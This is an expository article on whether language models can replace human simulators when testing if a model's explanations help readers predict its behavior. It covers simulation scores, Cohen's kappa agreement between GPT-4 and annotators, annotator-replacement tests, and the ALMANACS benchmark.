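# Can language models replace human readers in testing whether explanations predict a model's behavior?

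## What does a simulator do, and why use a language model as one?

A language model that answers a question can usually also produce an explanation of its answer. The explanation may be fluent, and even true, and still give its reader a wrong idea of how the model will answer the next question. In a simulation test, a reader studies the explanation and predicts the model's answers to related questions, and the experimenter compares the predictions with the model's actual answers. An explanation that carries real information about the model should make the predictions more accurate, a property researchers call simulatability.

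The first tests of this kind used human readers. Many researchers now have a second language model read the explanation and make the predictions, which costs far less. Some treat that model's score as an estimate of how well the explanation would help people predict. This is safe only if the second model predicts as people would, or differs from them in ways that don't affect the conclusion.

### One test from start to finish

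*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model is asked "Can eagles fly?" It answers yes, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader sees the question, the answer and the explanation, and must predict the same model's answer to "Can penguins fly?" The reader knows that penguins cannot fly, but predicts yes because a model that applied the rule "all birds can fly" would answer yes. The experimenter then asks the model the penguin question. If it answers yes, the prediction was right, and the explanation was useful despite being false. Otherwise, the prediction was wrong, although the reader reasoned correctly from the explanation.

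The model under study is the target model. The penguin question is a counterfactual, meaning a new input related to the one that the target model has explained. Whoever makes the prediction is the simulator: a human simulator is a person, and a model simulator is another language model. (Other names in the literature for a model simulator include "predictor", "judge" and "user-LLM".)

Real explanations fail this test in less obvious ways. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, because a BLT contains pork and pork is not commonly eaten in a Muslim-majority country. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation contained no factual errors, but it implied a rule that GPT-4 did not follow on the second question.

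Explanations don't cover every counterfactual. A reader can infer the model's answer about pigs and chopsticks from "omnivores can use chopsticks" but not from "omnivores can eat meat", and Chen and colleagues call the question unsimulatable in the second case. They also told their human simulators to keep to the target model's claims even where these are false. Where a needed fact was missing, the simulators were to assume that the target model has it right, and to look it up if necessary. Suppose the explanation gives the height of Olympus Mons as 22 kilometers and the counterfactual is whether the mountain would stick out of the Japan Trench. The simulator looks up the trench's depth, finds about 8 kilometers, and predicts yes. The prediction therefore depends on general knowledge by design, and simulators with different knowledge may make different predictions from the same explanation.

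Even with these rules, people disagree. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the counterfactual was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation revealed a method (compare the lifespans), so they made a prediction. Others made no prediction because they saw nothing in the explanation about turtles or sharks.

### From predictions to scores

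In an invented example, a simulator is given 20 counterfactuals. With the explanation, it judges 15 of them predictable and gets 13 of those right. It guesses on the other 5 and gets 3 right. In a separate round without the explanation, it gets 12 of the 20 right. The usual scores are calculated from these counts.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | correct predictions ÷ all counterfactuals | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
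| Simulation precision | correct predictions on counterfactuals judged predictable ÷ number judged predictable | 13 ÷ 15 = 0.87 |
| No-explanation baseline | simulation accuracy when the simulator sees everything except the explanation | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |
| Explanation gain | simulation accuracy with the explanation − no-explanation baseline | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Normalized gain | explanation gain ÷ (1 − no-explanation baseline) | 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50 |

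A prediction is correct here when it matches the target model's actual answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Chen and colleagues report simulation precision, which was about 80% for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions. Precision is hard to compare across simulators because each one decides which counterfactuals are predictable, so a cautious reader and a bold one are scored on different sets of questions. Precision alone also can't show how much the explanation helped, since a simulator might have done nearly as well without it.

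The no-explanation baseline deals with that second problem. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the simulator makes one prediction after seeing the original question, the target model's answer and the counterfactual, then predicts again with the explanation added. The difference in accuracy is the explanation gain. The paper introduced the normalized version because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain of only 0.05, but it removes half of the errors. Across 18 target models, with language models as simulators, the gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalization.

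Normalized gain is unreliable when the baseline is close to 1, because the denominator is then tiny and small chance variations in the data can change the result greatly. The formula also treats perfect prediction as the maximum, which no simulator can reach if the target model answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly sampling answers from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

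Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the target model's behavior from its explanation. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can have one of these properties without another. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of all the target model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. The BLT explanation was plausible but misleading. On their yes/no questions, the correlation between precision and human ratings of plausibility was only 0.01.

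Researchers disagree about what a model simulator is for. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is human. On that view, a model simulator stands in for a person, and its predictions are good to the extent that they match a person's. Mayne and colleagues want to know whether explanations contain information about the target model's behavior, and any competent predictor will do for that purpose. If a simulator picked up information that no person could use, that would be a fault in the first kind of study but might be an advantage in the second. Much of the confusion about model simulators comes from using studies of faithfulness to draw conclusions about human understanding.

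### The human studies behind the method

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the tests to replace the field's habit of judging explanations by intuition. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In the paper's version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different one.

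Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave that second task its present form, in which the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the output. They tested five explanation methods on two small classifiers, one that labels film reviews positive or negative and one that estimates from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their simulators were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who were paid $15 an hour and gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again on the same new inputs. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, and only the second included explanations.

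Two controls in this design still matter for model simulators. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples apart from the test items so that an explanation could not reveal the output (label leakage). They also balanced the data so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right. A student who ignored the classifier and gave the true label would have scored 50% on the forward test.

Few of the methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a single decision, raised the students' accuracy on the census data by 11 points. A method that showed a similar past case raised their accuracy on counterfactuals by 9.5 points. Both estimates had margins of error of about 9 points either way, and the other effects were too uncertain to show a benefit. The students' ratings of explanation quality did not predict whether they answered correctly, so a cheaper study that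 only asks people whether an explanation is good would not have measured the same thing.

### Why researchers turned to model simulators

Human studies are expensive because narrowing those wide margins takes many judgments. A guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so one prediction provides almost no evidence about an explanation, and each explanation needs several counterfactuals. People also read the same explanation differently, so each counterfactual needs several readers. For their yes/no questions, Chen and colleagues used ten counterfactuals per explanation and three annotators per counterfactual, at $0.60 a judgment. That makes 30 judgments and $18 for one explanation, or $18,000 for a thousand. Adding a baseline without explanations would double the cost. Chen and colleagues also had to screen annotators with an 11-question exam and answer the annotators' questions over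 chat during the work.

The recent studies are far larger. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 question-counterfactual pairs, 18 target models, five model simulators and two conditions, for a total of 1.26 million predictions. Paying people $0.60 per prediction would have cost about $756,000. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with the small model GPT-4o-mini as simulator for a total of about $7.

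Human studies are slow as well as expensive. In *ALMANACS*, an automated benchmark for explanation methods, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) observe that a developer who depends on human studies cannot tune a method automatically, because each small adjustment would need a new round of participants. They add that other researchers had already generated an explanation for every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, which is more than people could check. They still describe human evaluation as the gold standard and their benchmark as a complement to it.

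Setting up a model simulator can be as simple as writing a prompt. The prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the simulator the original question, the target model's reasoning and answer, and the new question. It instructs the simulator to predict the other AI's behavior, "not to answer the question yourself". A second run leaves out the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave human participants much the same instruction, asking them to predict the "robot's" answer and leave aside their own view of the correct one. A model may not follow such an instruction, since a capable model can often work out the correct answer and offer that as its prediction.

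A simulator can also be trained instead of prompted. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one model learns to imitate the target model with the help of explanations, and another learns from the same data without them. The paper uses the difference in their accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations are to people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluation scheme already allowed a proxy to replace human participants. They considered this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy. By that standard, a model simulator's low price does not justify using it until someone has compared it with people.

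### Four ways to agree with people

A language model can agree with human simulators in at least four ways, and it may agree in some but not others. The model and the humans may make the same prediction on each item, have the same average score, rank a set of explanation methods in the same order, or improve by the same amount after reading an explanation.

Equal average scores are the weakest evidence that a language model can replace a human reader. In the invented example below, a person and a language model each predict the target model's answers to ten counterfactuals.

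| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | |
| Human simulator | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | 7 of 10 |
| Model simulator | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 7 of 10 |

Both have a simulation accuracy of 0.70, but they make the same prediction on only four items out of ten. The usual measure for item-by-item agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

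kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The person answers yes four times in ten and the model six times in ten, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 of the items. They actually agree on 0.40, so their kappa is (0.40 − 0.48) ÷ 0.52, or about −0.15, slightly worse than chance. An experimenter who used this model to find the counterfactuals that mislead people would pick the wrong ones every time.

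Vision researchers met the same difficulty when they compared neural networks with people. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that two systems can reach the same accuracy while failing on different images. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to compare errors trial by trial. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), two classifiers with very different accuracies can never have highly consistent errors, so similar accuracy is still necessary for close agreement on errors.

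Two judges can disagree on many single items and still produce similar rankings, because scattered errors tend to cancel in an average. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested this on a related task, in which five model judges and human voters chose the better of two AI systems' responses. The median kappa between judge and voters was only 0.22, but the median rank correlation over the nine systems was 0.67, which corresponds to the same order for about 30 of the 36 possible pairs. Both figures fell short of the thresholds set in advance, 0.6 for kappa and 0.8 for the rankings. With so few systems, the rankings alone also could not show whether the errors were random or came from a systematic bias, which need not cancel. *ConSim* reports consistent rankings of explanation methods, but only between one model simulator and another, which does not establish that human readers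 would rank the methods the same way.

Checking whether a model simulator and people agree on the gain from an explanation requires their scores without it as well as with it. Suppose people score 0.55 without an explanation, 0.75 with explanation method A and 0.65 with method B. A model simulator scores 0.80 without an explanation, 0.86 with A and 0.83 with B. Both rank A above B, so a developer who only needs to choose between the methods could rely on the model. But A improves people's score by 20 points and the model's by only 6, so the model's gain would badly understate how much the explanations help people. The model could also overstate the gain if it makes good use of an explanation that people cannot follow.

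If a language model and human readers made identical predictions on every item, both with and without the explanation, they would agree in all four ways. If their predictions match only when they see the explanation, their baselines without it may still differ, and so may their gains from it.

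## How often do human and model simulators give the same answer?

Two studies have measured item-by-item agreement between human and model simulators using Cohen's kappa. In both, a version of GPT-4 agreed with individual people roughly as well as those people agreed with one another, and the researchers then used the model for much of the remaining work. But on some of the tasks the people agreed only moderately with one another, so a simulator can match that level of agreement and still disagree with most readers on perhaps one item in six.

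### How kappa works

Suppose a person and a language model each predict a target model's answers to the same 100 counterfactuals. Their raw match rate is the share of counterfactuals on which they predict the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this rate for the agreement they would reach by chance if each gave every answer as often as before, but without regard to the counterfactual.

| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no | Total |
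|---|---|---|---|
| Person predicts yes | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Person predicts no | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The person and the model both say yes on 45 of 100 items and both say no on 30, so observed agreement is 0.75. The person says yes 55% of the time and the model 60%, so by chance both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the items and both would say no on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

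The same 75% can mean much less when nearly all the answers are yes. Suppose both raters say yes on 72 of 100 items and no on 3, the person alone says yes on 13, and the model alone says yes on 12. They again agree on 75 items, but two raters who each say yes about 85% of the time would agree on about 74 by chance, so kappa falls to 0.05. A raw match rate, such as the 60% that Hong and Roth found between a model's predictions and people's, is therefore hard to interpret. It would correspond to a kappa of 0.2 if the answers were evenly balanced, but kappa could be zero or less if they were lopsided.

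Kappa measures agreement between two raters without treating either as correct. It also doesn't depend on the target model's real answer, so two simulators who make the same wrong prediction count as agreeing. This makes it suitable for testing whether a model predicts what people would predict, including when the explanation misleads them.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. With three people, researchers usually average it over the three pairs, and they average the model's kappa over its pairings with each person. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". These labels are general and don't show whether agreement is good enough for a given purpose.

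### GPT-4 and the paid annotators

The main validation comes from Chen and colleagues, who used two datasets. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, such as the one about the BLT in Casablanca. Each item in Stanford Human Preference is a post with two replies. The target model picks the more helpful reply and explains why, and the simulator then predicts which of two replies the target model would pick under a different post.

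Chen and colleagues expected people's free guesses to differ, so they framed the task as logical entailment. Annotators judged whether the original question, the target model's answer and its explanation together implied an answer to the counterfactual. If not, they recorded that no guess was possible. Each counterfactual had three annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had to answer at least 9 of the 11 exam questions correctly.

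The model simulators received the same rules in a prompt, along with worked examples. In one example, the target model has claimed that an elephant weighs about one pound and a macaque about twenty, and the sample answer is that the target model will also deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger. In another, the target model has said that Marco Rubio is a Christian. The counterfactual question is whether Barack Obama is one, and the sample answer makes no guess about what the target model will say.

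Both the people and the models were therefore following set rules. A casual reader of an explanation might rely on a hunch about the model or expect it to be right, but these rules largely exclude both. The kappas below measure how well GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched trained annotators applying an entailment rule, and they may not carry over to casual readers.

| Dataset | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
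|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

The July 2023 preprint by Chen and colleagues and the version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning report the same six agreement figures. These must be plain kappas, although a caption in the published version describes them as ratios to the human–human average. If they were ratios, the human–human figures would be exactly 1. Dividing the kappas by the human–human average gives GPT-4 ratios of 0.96 on StrategyQA and 1.12 on the preference data, and GPT-3 ratios of 0.67 and 0.22.

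The difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is large on both datasets, but the gaps between GPT-4 and a human annotator (0.018 and 0.031) could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, but they mention 1,532 counterfactuals in a related analysis. With that many balanced items, the kappa of a single pair of raters has a standard error of about 0.02.

Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can approximate human simulators, and they used it for all the main experiments on the preference data, even though it agreed with people less there than on StrategyQA. They justified this choice by pointing out that the human annotators agreed with each other even less than they did with GPT-4, and suggested that GPT-4's judgments were less noisy. For StrategyQA they used people, to be sure that their conclusions held for human readers.

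Chen and colleagues used people as simulators for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the preference data, which complicates one of their findings. Average precision was higher on the preference data (89.0% against 79.8%), even though the target models were less accurate on that task (66.7% against 75.9%). They infer that explanations of an easier task are not necessarily more precise, but some of the 9.2-point gap in precision may come from the change of simulator.

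### What equal agreement implies

Even if GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, it may not be able to replace them, as a simple model of annotator error shows.

We assume that every counterfactual has a consensus answer, the one most readers would give, and that yes and no are equally common among these answers. Each person differs from the consensus on a fraction e of the counterfactuals, at random and independently of everyone else. The model simulator differs from it on a fraction d, also independently.

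Two people agree when both follow the consensus or both depart from it, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is one half. Putting these into the formula for kappa gives

human–human kappa = [(1 − e)² + e² − ½] ÷ ½ = (1 − 2e)²

A person and the model agree with probability (1 − e)(1 − d) + ed, which gives

model–human kappa = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2d)

On StrategyQA, the human–human kappa is 0.504, so 1 − 2e = √0.504 ≈ 0.71 and the human error rate e is about 14.5%. GPT-4's kappa with humans is 0.486, so 1 − 2d = 0.486 / 0.71 ≈ 0.685 and GPT-4's error rate d is about 16%. The other error rates are calculated the same way.

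| Dataset | Departures by a person | Departures by GPT-4 | Departures by GPT-3 | Kappa of a perfect consensus simulator with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 14.5% | 16% | 26% | 0.71 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 24% | 21% | 44% | 0.51 |

The last column gives the kappa with an individual that a true stand-in for human readers would reach. A simulator that always gave the consensus answer would have d = 0 and a kappa of 1 − 2e. That is well above the human–human kappa, which is lowered by the errors of two people instead of one. GPT-4's kappas of 0.486 and 0.296 are far below the 0.71 and 0.51 in the last column. Matching the human–human kappa means only that GPT-4 is about as reliable as one more annotator.

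Studies rarely rely on one annotator. If three people vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them depart from the consensus. That would happen on 5.7% of the StrategyQA items and 15% of the preference items. With five people, the majority would be wrong on 2.4% and 10%. GPT-4 departs from the consensus on 16% of the StrategyQA items and 21% of the preference items, so it does worse than the panel of three on both datasets, though it slightly outperforms a single person on the preference data.

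Running GPT-4 several times and taking a vote would probably not close this gap. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently a language model labels items in MNLI, a dataset in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to the entailment judgment that Chen and colleagues asked for. They drew 20 labels for each item from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with settings chosen to increase the variation between runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was 0.96 among the 20 labels and 0.70 among five people. When the model made a mistake, it usually made the same mistake again. Elangovan and colleagues point out that chance-corrected measures such as kappa are designed for random human error and do not detect such systematic errors.

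### How far the calculation can be trusted

These error rates are illustrative, since the real task differed from the assumptions in several ways. Most obviously, simulators had a third option, "cannot guess". This answer was common, since only about 59% of the StrategyQA counterfactuals and 78.5% of those in the preference data counted as predictable.

The conclusion about the consensus simulator also holds with a third answer if errors follow the pattern simulated in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), where annotators give the true label on most items and draw a label at random from the overall mix on the rest. The human–human kappa is then the square of the share of items on which a person does not draw at random, regardless of how many answers there are or how common each one is. The perfect consensus simulator therefore still reaches 0.71 and 0.51, and only the error rates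 change. If 41% of the consensus answers on StrategyQA are "cannot guess" and the rest divide evenly between yes and no, people depart from the consensus on about 19% of the items and GPT-4 on about 21%.

The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. Chen and colleagues found that, across the 1,532 counterfactuals, GPT-4 agreed with people more often where people agreed more with each other (correlation 0.398). They take this as a sign that GPT-4 shares some human patterns of behavior.

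However, the simple model gives nearly the same correlation even if every item is equally hard. This is because any yes/no prediction must contradict at least one person when three people split two to one, while a simulator that usually follows the consensus will usually match all three when they agree. If agreement on an item is measured as the share of matching pairs, the expected correlation is 0.38 with the error rates for StrategyQA and 0.34 with those for the preference data. The observed correlation therefore adds little to the kappas, and it is weak evidence that the same questions are hard for GPT-4 and for people.

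Agreement is more informative when measured separately on the items where people are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues did this for MNLI, comparing people's majority label with the model's majority label.

| MNLI items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Agreement of human majority with model majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
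| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. This advantage comes entirely from items on which people disagreed, which lower the human agreement figure. When people were unanimous, the model gave a different label 11% of the time, compared with 20% on SNLI, a similar dataset.

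The 1.00 in the table deserves some caution because the items were selected for unanimous agreement among five people. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them, so a fair human benchmark would be lower. Even so, ambiguity in the question alone does not explain why a model would contradict five people who all agree. These errors matter most for a simulator because they occur where an explanation gives people a clear expectation. The overall kappas for GPT-4 combine these items with the disputed ones.

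People can disagree without either being wrong, as with the question about turtles and sharks, where annotators differed over whether the explanation supported any prediction. Suppose that on questions like this, two thirds of readers decline to guess and the other third all make the same prediction. Two readers chosen at random will then agree 56% of the time. A model that always declines will agree with a random reader 67% of the time, which is higher than the human figure, even though the model never answers as the minority does. If the minority's predictions are wrong, testing with this model will not show that the explanation misleads a third of its readers.

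Omar and colleagues simulated this situation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group often passed their test for replacing a human annotator, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered. GPT-4's small advantage on the preference data might mean that it was less noisy than people, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but it might therefore also mean that GPT-4 consistently took the more common of two reasonable readings.

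The preference data also contain a sign that the simple model fails. If GPT-4 departed from the human consensus on 21% of the items, regardless of what the target model answered, it could predict the target model correctly at most 79% of the time, even if the consensus were always right. But its precision on these data was 85% to 93%, depending on the target model and the type of explanation.

There are two likely reasons. GPT-4 and the annotators may have disagreed mainly about whether a counterfactual was predictable. Precision ignores the items on which the simulator declines to guess, so GPT-4's precision could still be a fair estimate of the human one. Or GPT-4's guesses may have been closer than people's to the target model's real answers, which is plausible because one of the target models was GPT-4 itself. Its precision would then overestimate the human one. A single kappa cannot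 show which reason applies, because it counts a disagreement over whether to guess in the same way as a disagreement over the answer.

### Summaries and medical advice

The second validation extends the method from yes/no questions to longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies summaries of news articles and answers to patients' questions. Two members of the earlier team also worked on this paper. The medical questions came from a Taiwanese health website, and the annotators read them in machine translation.

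Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit and colleagues used a checklist instead. GPT-4 Turbo broke each explanation into separate points. An explanation of a news summary might become "the key event and when it occurred", "surprising or contradictory details", "relevant quotes" and "related earlier events". Raters then marked which of these points appeared in a new article and which appeared in the target model's summary of it. The precision score is the share of points that appeared in the summary. The medical task used one list of facts about the patient to look for in the question and another of suggestions to look for in the answer.

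Three students rated each task, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the same material.

| Pair of raters | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Students 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Students 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Average of the student pairs | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and student 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and student 2 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and student 3 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
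| Average of the GPT-4 Turbo pairs | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other. On average, the model's agreement with people was higher than people's agreement with each other on one task and lower on the other, but both comparisons use little data. Each student made about 260 judgments on the medical task, but agreement between students could be measured only on the three explanations they shared, each with three counterfactuals. Judgments about several points in the same text are also not independent. The reported significance test shows that the raters agreed more than they would by chance, but it doesn't test whether the model agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other.

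On news, GPT-4 Turbo's lead depends on student 2, who agreed poorly with student 1 and had the lowest agreement with the model. Without student 2, the only remaining human pair has a kappa of 0.71, which is higher than the model's average of 0.68. Student 3, who had the highest agreement with the model, did not finish the work and contributed only 73 judgments.

The news labels were also unbalanced. Of the 76 articles, 74 contained all the points they were supposed to, and the summaries contained 81% to 89% of the points. When nearly every correct mark is "present", a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa, as in the second invented example above. The students' kappa of 0.54 may reflect the balance of the labels more than differences in how they read the texts.

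The medical labels were more evenly split, with 51% to 59% of the suggestions appearing in the answers. The students agreed closely on these labels, with all three pairs between 0.73 and 0.76, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them less. Applying the simple error model to the averages gives a departure rate of about 7% for a student and 12% for GPT-4 Turbo. These estimates are rough because there were only three shared explanations, but they suggest that a model can look like a better substitute for people on a task where people are inconsistent than on one where they are reliable.

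Many of the medical lists were also faulty. The students judged that GPT-4 Turbo had broken down 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones (17 of 30). Most of the faulty lists left out a point. Others contained a mistake, such as listing "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation gave it as a possible cause. Limpijankit and colleagues note that the errors often concern minor details. Still, the students and GPT-4 Turbo worked from the same lists, so they could agree perfectly about a list that misrepresents the explanation, and kappa would not reveal the error.

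The raters' task was also easier than the one in Chen and colleagues' earlier study. The raters saw the new output and checked whether it contained certain points. The simulators in the earlier study had to work out an answer they hadn't seen, and decide whether the explanation supported any answer at all. Kappas of 0.6 or 0.7 on the checklist therefore don't show that models had become better at predicting what people would predict. The prediction is built into the scoring rule, which assumes that a reader expects every listed point to appear in the output. Agreement on the checklist doesn't test whether real readers expect this.

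### Tests for replacing an annotator

Two recent statistical tests formalize the idea of "one more annotator". Both tests are meant for labeling tasks in general, but simulation with a fixed set of answers has the same form.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator in turn, checking whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It may replace human annotators if it passes this comparison for at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label every item, and in large online studies they often don't.

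Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. Repeating this on many resampled sets of items shows how much the result varies. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10% of the all-human level. For example, if human agreement is 0.50, disagreement is also 0.50 and may rise to 0.55, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.45.

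The published kappas allow a rough version of this comparison. A panel of two people and a model contains one human–human pair and two model–human pairs, so its average kappa is one third of the human–human kappa plus two thirds of the average model–human kappa.

| Simulator and task | Three people | Two people and the model | Lowest acceptable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | within the limit |
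| GPT-3, StrategyQA | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.45 | below it |
| GPT-4, Stanford Human Preference | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 | within the limit |
| GPT-3, Stanford Human Preference | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.19 | below it |
| GPT-4 Turbo, news summaries | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | within the limit |
| GPT-4 Turbo, medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | below it |

These are point estimates, and the actual test also requires ruling out sampling error. Omar and colleagues found that this often takes about 100 items, far more than the nine explanation-counterfactual pairs that the students shared. The comparison still supports a modest version of Chen and colleagues' claim, that on their data GPT-4 could probably have replaced one of the three annotators without much loss. The estimate for the medical task suggests the opposite, but Limpijankit and colleagues still used GPT-4 Turbo as the only rater when they extended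 both tasks to more models.

Neither test supports using a model as the only simulator. Both measure whether the model is about as good as a typical individual, but on StrategyQA an individual's error rate was roughly 14.5%, compared with roughly 5.7% for a panel of three.

Human agreement on the preference data, at 0.265, is also only just above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for the test. The allowance grows with human disagreement, so a model that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree at all. In the simulations, this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1.

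These tests can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the human annotators, because the human labels are the only standard. This matters less for simulators than for ordinary labeling, because a model that replaces human simulators is meant to match their predictions, even the wrong ones. If an explanation misleads people, the model should make the same wrong prediction.

A model's passing on one task is weak evidence that it will pass on another. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with tasks such as recognizing irony and making moral judgments. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompting technique. Every model passed on one text dataset, and none passed on another, which concerned persuasiveness. Newer models were not always closer to people. With the best prompts, Google's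 Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on only 8 of 17, the same as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open-weight model. If simulation is like these tasks, GPT-4's agreement with people on StrategyQA does not guarantee agreement on a different kind of question or by a later model.

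## Do human and model simulators reach the same verdict on which explanations help?

A developer choosing between explanation methods mostly needs to know which ones help readers predict the target model. In the few studies that have compared human and model simulators on this question, the results usually matched. But in most of these studies, neither people nor models clearly predicted better with one explanation than with another, or than with none, so the matching results are weak evidence that models can replace people.

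### How ALMANACS works

ALMANACS, the automated benchmark by Mills and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison because people and GPT-4 saw the same material. Each question describes a scenario and asks for a yes-or-no answer. In one, the target model plays a doctor who can save either a group of patients or a single patient. Five phrases in the scenario vary, such as the size of the group and the identity of the single patient, and each has 15 possible values. The benchmark has 15 templates like this one for each of 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking.

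The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a simulator cannot do well by solving them. The test questions also contain phrases that never appear in the training questions, which makes it harder to predict an answer by finding a near-identical case. For each test question, the simulator sees the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers. In the explanation conditions, it also sees an explanation of each answer. It never sees an explanation for the test question itself, which prevents label leakage. The no-explanation baseline is strong because the simulator still has ten examples of the target model's behavior.

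Both the target model's answer and the prediction are probabilities of "yes". The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability p is from the actual probability y:

divergence = y × ln(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p))

The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and grows quickly when a prediction is confident and wrong. If the target model says yes with probability 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.09 and a prediction of 0.2 scores 0.83.

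Mills and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two small open-weight models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. One method shows a similar question that the target model answered differently. Another asks the target model for a rationale, its own step-by-step account of the answer. The other two are salience methods, which list the 25 words or word fragments they score as most important to the answer.

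None of the four types of explanation reliably helped GPT-4. Its mean divergence for Flan-Alpaca was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

### Can GPT-4 use a good explanation at all?

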